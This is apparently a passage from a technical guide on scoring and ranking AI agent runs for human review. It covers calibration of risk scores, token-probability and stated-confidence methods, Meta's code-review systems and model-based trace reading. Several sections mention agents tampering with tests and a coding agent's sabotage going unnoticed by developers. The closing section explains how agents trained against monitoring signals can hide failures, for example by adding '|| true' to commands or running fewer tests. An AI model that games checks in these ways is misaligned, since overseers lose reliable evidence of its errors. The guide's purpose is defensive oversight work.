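$$p = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(s) + b\big), \qquad \text{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, a raw score of 0.9 becomes a probability of 0.65. As long as $a$ is positive, the order of the runs and the AUROC stay the same.

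Calibration can fail on runs unlike those used in training. When Shi and colleagues tested on TerminalBench with a scaffold absent from training, only 69% of the runs estimated to have at least an 85% chance of success succeeded.

A change in the base rate is easier to correct. Suppose a team trains a score on benchmark runs, half of which fail, and uses it on everyday work in which one run in twenty fails. If the signals look the same within failed runs and within successful runs in both settings, only the odds need adjusting:

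$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the old base rate and $\pi'$ the new one. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by 1/19 gives 0.21 to 1, or a risk of 17%. Without this correction, the team would greatly overestimate the number of failures in its queue.

### Token probabilities

Ordinary logs contain what the agent wrote and did, but some methods also use the model's certainty. For each token it writes, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and chooses one. A low probability for the chosen token may indicate uncertainty.

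Zhang and colleagues turn these probabilities into a score with a method they call Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It computes 48 features, including how much the probabilities vary within a step, how they change between steps, their values in the first and last steps, and the number of steps. Logistic regression then combines the features or selects a smaller set. The table compares the smaller version with the agent's stated confidence on three sets of questions, from mostly factual (SimpleQA) to expert-level (Humanity's Last Exam):

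| Questions | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.655 | 0.752 | 0.121 | 0.068 |
| GPQA | 0.593 | 0.706 | 0.454 | 0.102 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.614 | 0.644 | 0.656 | 0.031 |

The method is much better calibrated than the agent's own stated confidence, but it ranks runs only moderately well. On Humanity's Last Exam, it has its best ECE and its worst AUROC, meaning its probabilities are right on average but separate correct from incorrect answers poorly.

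Calibration also transferred less well than ranking. A version trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, reached an AUROC of 0.645 on Humanity's Last Exam, about the same as the version trained on that exam, but its ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.504. This is probably because success rates differed between the two sets, and the correction for base rates might have removed much of the error.

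On GAIA, which tests assistants on tasks that need planning and tools, a version trained on seven other benchmarks had an ECE of 0.118 and an AUROC of 0.647. A version trained on GAIA itself ranked runs slightly better (AUROC 0.686) but was worse calibrated (ECE 0.142).

A reviewer can use this method only if the model's provider returns token probabilities and the scaffold saves them. Zhang and colleagues obtained them for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o as well as for open models. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, couldn't apply the method to Claude Sonnet 4.6 because its interface doesn't expose token probabilities.

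The same study suggests that teams without token probabilities may be able to predict failure nearly as well. Pan and colleagues computed 31 features, such as repeated actions, loops and errors, from the visible logs of web agents and combined them with logistic regression. In tests of four models on two benchmarks, the visible features had a higher AUROC than Holistic Trajectory Calibration in four of the eight comparisons, with values between 0.676 and 0.848. For Claude they reached 0.709 and 0.772.

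These figures don't apply directly to finished runs. Pan and colleagues scored partial traces to predict whether the agent had already made an error it would never correct. A language model judged where that error occurred. A partial trace that ends late in a run is more likely to include such an error, so some of the AUROC may come from knowing how far the run has gone.

Open models also give access to their internal states, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained simple classifiers on these states for three small coding models. On short Bash, SQL and Python tasks, a classifier based on the states at the agent's actions reached AUROCs between 0.650 and 0.842, compared with 0.575 to 0.800 for Holistic Trajectory Calibration. Each model attempted each task once, so these AUROCs compare successes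 and failures on different tasks. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained similar classifiers on the early turns of repeated attempts, the within-task AUROC averaged 0.51, although the repository could be identified almost perfectly from the internal states. Their test stopped at ten turns, so the internal states from a finished run might be more informative.

### Stated confidence

An agent's stated confidence is easier to obtain, because a team only has to ask for a number in the prompt. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer hard questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. Each model attempted each question eight times.

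The confidence stated at the last step predicted failure well, with an average AUROC of 0.85 across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through the run, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities averaged above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining five measures with logistic regression or boosted trees predicted failure no better than stated confidence alone at any point.

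Li and colleagues attribute the late rise to changes of direction. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 95% once it found the right person's Wikipedia page. The early confidence figures applied to searches the agent soon abandoned. On BrowseComp, one of the three sets of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such change.

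On command-line tasks, the signal came earlier. For three models on TerminalBench, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through the run and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that the signal came earlier because commands change files, which makes it harder to abandon an approach without consequences. The last stated value ranked runs better than an average over the run, so it is the better choice for reviewing finished runs.

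It isn't clear how much of the 0.85 comes from recognising hard questions, because the AUROC pools all questions and a model may be less confident on hard ones. Another of the study's measures suggests that this could explain a lot. For two of the models, the researchers measured how much the eight answers to each question disagreed. All eight attempts get the same value, so the measure can't separate right answers from wrong ones within a question. It still averaged an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.84 for the same models' final confidence.

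Stated confidence also predicted failure much better in Li and colleagues' study than in Zhang and colleagues' study, with an average AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.61 on Humanity's Last Exam. Li and colleagues used newer models, a different scaffold and only a sample of the questions, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. A team should check how well its own agent's confidence predicts failure before relying on it.

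Agents' stated confidence needs correction because agents are overconfident. At the end of a run, their average confidence was 65%, although most answers were wrong, and the expected calibration error was 0.34. A team should therefore choose a cutoff based on its own past runs. In this study, flagging every run with a final confidence below 90% caught 76% of failures with a precision of 88%, but precision depends on how often the agent fails, and 62% of these runs had failed. For an agent that fails one time in twenty, about one in five flagged runs would be a failure, assuming the cutoff caught the same share of failures and wrongly flagged the same share of successes. A cutoff of 80% would raise that to nearly two in five but catch only 46% of failures.

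## Ranking runs for review

A risk score ranks runs, but a team still has to decide how many to read, which to read regardless of score, and how to check on those nobody opens.

### Building the queue

Before ranking anything, the team reruns any run that an outage or a usage limit ended.

It then replaces each raw signal, not only run length, with its percentile among past runs by the same agent on the same kind of task. This needs a fairly long history. With 20 past runs, "longer than 95% of them" means longer than all but one, so a single odd run can move the threshold. The history starts again when the model or scaffold changes. Until enough new runs have built up, the team should read a larger random share of that agent's runs.

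Percentiles don't show whether an agent usually works badly, so the ranking should also take into account the agent's track record. Meta uses track records in RADAR, a system that decides which code changes can skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes how RADAR treats "runbooks", stored prompts that each tell an AI agent how to make one type of change, such as removing dead code. RADAR can merge a runbook's changes without human review only if the runbook has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, has had few changes reverted or rejected by human reviewers, and has merged enough changes to make that record meaningful. RADAR may therefore require human review for an edit from one runbook but not for an identical edit from another.

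Signs of test tampering should go straight to a reviewer instead of being combined with other signals in a score. A score fitted to failures might give them too little weight, because edited tests don't reliably predict a wrong result. If 2% of runs involve tampering, the example rule from earlier would produce about 13 flags in 200 runs, and three or four of them would be correct. Meta uses a cruder rule that bars any runbook with a word such as "test" in its name from merging automatically, so that nobody changes the test infrastructure without human oversight.

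The team ranks the remaining runs by expected loss, which is the estimated probability of failure multiplied by the cost of an error that nobody notices. If reading times differ a lot, it should also divide by the time a review takes. In this invented example, the cost is the work needed to repair the damage later:

| Task | Probability of failure | Cost if unnoticed | Expected loss | Reading time | Expected loss per minute of reading |
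|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a help page | 60% | 30 minutes | 18 minutes | 5 minutes | 3.6 |
| Add a filter to an internal dashboard | 50% | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 6 |
| Move customer records to a new database | 20% | 30 hours | 6 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
| Change how invoices are rounded | 10% | 40 hours | 4 hours | 20 minutes | 12 |

The invoice change ranks last by probability alone, second by expected loss, and first by expected loss per minute of reading. A reviewer with half an hour should read it and the two small changes, since that isn't enough time to finish reviewing the database move.

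Estimates of how much harm a bad run could do will be guesses, and three levels such as 1, 10 and 100 are probably enough. For some code, a fixed rule is simpler. At Meta, a change that engineers write themselves must have human review if it touches open-source code or code covered by US financial-reporting law, however low its risk score.

Multiplying a run's risk score by the cost of an error requires a calibrated score. Suppose the true risks of two runs are 10% and 20%, but an uncorrected score gives 60% and 70%. The order is right, but the second run looks only 17% riskier when it is twice as risky. If an error in the first run would cost 1.5 times as much, the team would rank that run first, even though the second has the higher expected cost.

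#### Where to stop reading

A review queue also determines which runs go unreviewed. Meta decides which code changes can skip human review using its Diff Risk Score, a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Changes from runbooks with a strong record can skip review if they score among the safest 50%. The cutoff is the safest 20% for changes from other AI and automated sources, and the safest 5% by default for changes that people wrote.

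In Adams and colleagues' example of what Meta wants from the score, flagging 10% of changes would catch 60% of those that cause incidents. That is six times as many as flagging at random would catch. But if one change in a thousand causes an incident, only six in a thousand flagged changes would cause one.

Changes that RADAR reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. This shows that RADAR selects safe changes, but not that it reviews them as well as a person would, because the riskier changes went to people. RADAR also computes its score from the code change, not the trace, so these results don't show how well a score based on trace signals would work.

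### Predicting how long a review will take

The reading times in the table above are guesses too. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, predicted review effort for 33,707 pull requests that agents submitted to public code repositories. They counted a pull request as high-effort if its number of reviews and comments was in the top fifth. Their boosted trees used only facts available at submission, such as the number of changed lines, the types of files and the length of the description. The AUROC was 0.96 on pull requests submitted later than the training data, and a team that read the 20% with the highest predicted effort would have seen 69% of the high-effort ones.

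The model did worse on repositories it hadn't seen in training, with an AUROC of 0.83. The AUROC for the number of changed lines alone fell from 0.93 to 0.65 in the same comparison, so what counts as a large change seems to depend on the project.

Among pull requests with fewer than 51 changed lines, the AUROC was again 0.96, but precision was very low. Only 3.5% of the fifth that the model ranked highest were costly, because few pull requests of that size are costly.

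*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset, with human-written pull requests added, and got weaker results. Its models explained 20% of the variation in the number of review comments and 12% in the time to merge. Predicting an exact count is harder than picking out the top fifth, and the time to merge depends on factors outside the pull request, such as whether a reviewer is free.

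Pansuriya and colleagues also predicted whether maintainers would accept a pull request. The best model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases caught, was 0.958. But maintainers had accepted about 92% of the pull requests, so a program that always predicts acceptance would score 0.957. The model's AUROC was only 0.68. They recommend using such predictions as advice, not to make decisions automatically.

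Neither study predicts whether the code is wrong. Both count a faulty change as low effort if a reviewer approves it without comment. Dao and colleagues also found small pull requests that looked safe but stalled because the agent couldn't deal with subjective feedback. Predicted effort is therefore more useful in the ranking as an estimate of reading time than as a sign of risk, and grouping changes into a few size bands may work about as well as a model.

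### A queue of 200 runs

Suppose a team has 200 runs, 40 of them bad, and has time to review 40 runs. A flag marks 60% of the bad runs and 25% of the good ones. The flag's AUROC is 0.675, close to that of run length for a typical coding agent.

The flag marks 24 bad runs and 40 good ones, 64 in total, so 37.5% of the flagged runs are bad. The other 136 runs include 16 bad ones, or about 12%. If the reviewers choose at random within each group, they can expect these results:

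| Reviews | Bad runs found among flagged | Bad runs found among unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 from the whole queue at random | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 40 flagged | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 32 flagged and 8 unflagged | 12 | 1 | 13 |

Even this weak flag nearly doubles the number of bad runs found, though the team still misses 25 of the 40. If the team moves eight reviews to unflagged runs, it finds about two fewer bad runs, but those eight reviews provide its only direct evidence about what the flag misses.

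To estimate the total number of bad runs, the team lets each reviewed run stand for the others in its group:

$$\widehat{\text{bad}} = 12 \times \frac{64}{32} + 1 \times \frac{136}{8} = 24 + 17 = 41$$

The true number of bad runs is 40. From the same figures, the flag catches an estimated 24 of 41 bad runs, or 59%, close to the true 60%. If the reviewers had read only flagged runs, they would know the flag's precision but not whether they had missed 16 bad runs or none.

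However, an estimate from eight unflagged runs is very noisy. The sample has a 36% chance of containing no bad runs, which would lead the team to estimate that the flag misses none, and a 24% chance of containing two or more, which would raise the estimate to at least 34 missed runs. The team should combine results from several queues. If ten queues like this one yielded nine bad runs among 80 sampled unflagged runs, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged runs that are bad would be about 6% to 20%, or roughly 8 to 27 missed runs per queue. That range is still wide, but it is enough to show that unflagged runs can't be assumed safe.

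The formula also assumes that the 32 flagged runs are a random half of the 64. A team would normally read the flagged runs with the highest expected loss first, which should find more of the errors that cause large losses but makes the reviewed runs unrepresentative of the rest. To correct for this, the team can reserve a few reviews for randomly chosen lower-ranked flagged runs.

Reviewers may also not recognise every bad run they open. If they notice 70% of the failures they read, they will find about 10 or 11 of the 15 bad runs among the 40 flagged ones, and the estimate of missed runs will also be 30% too low. Reviewers may read less carefully when they know a run has no flags. The team could avoid this by hiding the signals on a random selection of both flagged and unflagged runs until the reviewer has reached a verdict.

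The random reviews also provide data for improving the score. A team that refits its score using only flagged runs can learn which flags were false alarms, but it gets no examples of failures that the score ranked too low.

### Signals compared with a length rule

Chen and colleagues tested how much their signals help people choose runs to read. Some signals track the agent's failures and loops, and others track events in the conversation, such as a customer rephrasing a request, asking for a human or saying thank you. They took existing runs from tau-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and picked 100 at random, 100 that had at least ten user messages, and 100 using a score that combined the signals.

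Three annotators labelled all 300 runs without knowing which method had selected each one. They counted a run as informative if it contained enough evidence for a developer to form at least one plausible idea about how to improve the agent, and a majority vote decided each label.

| Selection method | Informative runs | Failed runs | Informative, if failed | Informative, if successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
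| Random | 54 | 37 | 76% | 41% |
| At least ten user messages | 74 | 70 | 84% | 50% |
| Signals | 82 | 52 | 96% | 67% |

The signals clearly did better than random selection, but their lead of eight runs over the length rule could easily be due to chance (p = 0.232).

Of the 82 informative runs that the signals selected, 32 had succeeded, so a run could be informative without being wrong. For a reviewer who wants to catch wrong results, the simple length rule worked better. It selected 70 failed runs, while the signals selected 52, and a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance. Chen and colleagues designed the signals to find examples for training agents, not to catch failures, so their score is also meant to pick out strong successes.

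The annotators chose "success exemplar" as the main reason for only two of the 82 informative runs, so nearly all of the informative successes contained some problem. Chen and colleagues mention inefficient tool use and policy violations as problems that don't stop an agent from completing a task. A reviewer who cares about policy violations would want to see runs with violations even if the results were right.

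Chen and colleagues also adjusted the results to give all three methods the random sample's mix of failed and successful runs. After this adjustment, the signals scored 77.6% and the length rule scored 62.7%. The comparison is fair for a developer studying how an agent behaves, but it removes the length rule's main advantage for a reviewer, which is that it selects more failures.

The labels are uncertain. One annotator called 57% of the runs informative and another called 74% informative, a bigger difference than that between the signals and the length rule. The results also varied by type of task. On the airline tasks, between 86% and 96% of the selected runs were informative, depending on the selection method. On the shop's tasks, the share was 78% with the signals, 66% with the length rule and 35% with random selection.

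A team with customer-service agents could start by ranking runs by conversation length, which is easy to compute, and then check whether other signals help it find more failures. Typical coding benchmark runs have no user messages to count, so the experiment doesn't show how the two methods would compare on coding tasks.

### Having a model read every trace

Chen and colleagues avoid using a language model to read every run because they consider it too expensive. Huawei uses one to read every run of an internal agent that investigates the causes of incidents on a large cloud platform and produces hundreds of traces a day. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called LiteTrajEval.

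During setup, a language model reads outputs from past runs and writes rules for recognising warnings and errors. A program then applies these rules to each new run without using a model. It marks suspicious steps and shortens the trace to at most 50,000 characters, removing repeated text and cutting suspicious steps only after ordinary ones. A language model then reads the shortened trace once and reports which steps went wrong and why.

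Phan and colleagues tested it on 73 failed runs from two public collections:

| What the program used | General assistant tasks (44 runs) | Shop customer service (29 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 57% | 31% |
| Rules and one model call | 95–100% | 72–90% |

The percentages are the share of failed runs in which the program reported at least one suspicious step, and the ranges cover four models. The rules alone missed more than two thirds of the customer-service failures. In one of those runs, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose but keep the rest of the order. The shop's cancellation tool could only cancel whole orders. The agent told the customer that it could cancel the hose, then cancelled everything. The tool worked as designed and returned no error, but the model detected that the agent had promised something the tool couldn't do.

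Every run in the test had failed, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate, and a model that reported a problem in every run it read would score 100%. The reported locations are better evidence that the model identified the failures correctly. For 67% to 83% of the failures in runs where it reported a problem, it named a step within three steps of the place human annotators had marked. It could name several steps in one run, though, which makes a match easier.

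Having a model read all 73 runs cost between $0.11 and $1.33, depending on the model, which is much less than Chen and colleagues' objection suggests. A queue of 200 similar runs would cost about $0.30 to $4. At those prices, a team can have a model read every run and add its report to the score alongside the counts. The team would first need to measure how often the model reports problems in successful runs. Huawei hasn't measured this on its production traces because nobody has labelled them, although Phan and colleagues found the reports plausible when they inspected some by hand.

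### Watching several agents at once

Developers also have to decide where to look while agents are still working. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents in parallel, most often three. Ten arranged their screens to see every session at a glance. They mostly relied on simple cues, such as whether a spinner had stopped.

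People usually looked more closely at an agent when it had finished, asked a question, or hit an error, or when it was taking much longer than expected. They missed questions and errors most often, and sometimes discovered that an agent had been waiting a long time for an answer.

Long and colleagues then built a tool with a planning view, summaries of each session and a dashboard that highlights agents that need attention. Sixteen developers used it for one set of six small coding tasks and worked without it on another set. With the tool, they completed 63% more tasks per minute and ran about one more agent at a time, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

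The study doesn't show whether the tool helps people catch wrong results, because the participants didn't have to review the code. The four cues are also better at revealing a stuck agent than a mistaken one, because a mistaken agent can finish smoothly and appear on the dashboard as completed. It therefore makes sense to switch from the dashboard to the review queue once a run is complete.

### Whether reviewers act on flags

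A good ranking helps little if reviewers ignore it. *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* (Lewis, Lin and colleagues, 2013) reports on an earlier kind of risk flag, a program deployed across Google that marked files likely to contain bugs, based on how many bugs developers had fixed in them before. The researchers found no identifiable change in developers' behavior.

Peters (2013), in a review of the study, lists three properties that a flag needs according to the study. The developer must be able to act on it, the reason for it must be obvious, and it should favour files that are causing problems now over those that caused them long ago. Google's program lacked the first property, because a developer who learned that a file had a history of bugs still didn't know what to do about it, but it had the other two. The underlying method may still have been good at finding poor code.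 Boyter (2015), in a blog post, quotes one of the people behind the study as saying that the method had done well in developer reviews, and that automated uses, such as choosing which tests to run first, were probably more promising.

Trace signals can meet all three conditions if the team presents them well. They are always current because they concern a run that has just finished. The team can give the reviewer a reason and an action by replacing a score such as "Risk: 71%", which has neither, with a message such as "Step 8 changed the expected value in `test_dates.py` after the test failed; run the original test on the final code".

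*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes a five-week randomised trial at Meta on 15,794 code changes in the top 5% by Diff Risk Score. Half went through the usual review. For the other half, the system assigned an extra reviewer and warned the change's author if they tried to merge it without that reviewer's approval or another way of resolving the risk. The author could bypass the warning by giving a reason.

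| Outcome | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Changes abandoned by their authors | +13.1% |
| Final version below the high-risk threshold | +9.6% |
| Long review comments | +9.0% |
| All review comments | +6.2% |
| Time reviewers spent on the change | +1.0% |
| Time from publication to merging | +0.5% |
| Rejections by reviewers | No significant change |

The new process therefore changed what people did and added little time. But the trial tested the extra reviewer and the warning together, so it can't show how much each contributed or what effect displaying a risk score had. Adding another reviewer would produce some of the extra comments even on a change that carried no risk.

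The trial also didn't measure whether fewer defects reached users. One of its two main measures of success was the risk score, which authors had a reason to lower because changes below the threshold no longer needed the extra approval. Some authors probably made their changes safer, but others may have found edits that lowered the score without removing the risk, and the trial can't distinguish between the two.

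Reviewers may accept malicious code even after an explicit warning. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage by a coding agent. When a monitor warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code. If the two figures come from comparable groups, the warning helped a lot. For the most serious flags, a team might also require the reviewer to record a decision about the marked step before merging.

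### Training agents against the signals

Agents can learn to avoid flags, just as Meta's authors could learn to lower their scores. A signal is useful because some cause of failure also leaves a mark in the trace. If a developer trains an agent to leave fewer marks, the agent can learn either to make fewer mistakes or to make the same mistakes less visibly. Training rewards both equally, and making mistakes less visible may be easier.

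If a developer penalises an agent for tool errors, the agent may learn to check that a file exists before opening it. It may also learn to run fewer tests, or to add `|| true` to its shell commands so that they return zero even when they fail. All three habits lower the error count, but only the first makes the result more likely to be right.

A team could miss the change in the queue of 200 runs. Suppose that after training, 40 runs are still bad, but the flag now marks only 10% of the bad runs and 5% of the good ones. It flags 12 runs, of which 4 are bad, and the number of unflagged bad runs rises from 16 to 36. Precision is 33%, not much below the earlier 37.5%, so reviewers who read only flagged runs would see a similar share of bad runs and far fewer flags, and might wrongly conclude that the agent had improved. They would discover the problem over time through the random reviews, because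 the share of bad runs among the unflagged ones has risen from 12% to 19%.

Training can weaken a signal even if nobody uses it as a reward. For example, a developer may train only on runs whose traces raise no flags, or keep adjusting a prompt until the flags disappear. Chen and colleagues propose using their signals to select runs that would then supply training examples. In this setup, the signal determines only which runs people review, and correct judgements of those runs can still teach the agent the right behaviour. But if the corrections come mostly from flagged runs, the agent gets more training in avoiding the failures that the signals detect than the ones they miss. Over several rounds, the remaining failures would increasingly be ones the signals miss.

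Developers can slow this down by including randomly chosen runs in the training data and by keeping some signals for review only. Some signals, such as a deleted assertion, come from a program that compares final files. An agent will find these harder to avoid by changing how its trace looks, but it can still switch to a shortcut that leaves the tests alone. A team that buys its agent from another company usually won't know which signals the developer trained on, so it should remeasure the flag's performance with every new model.
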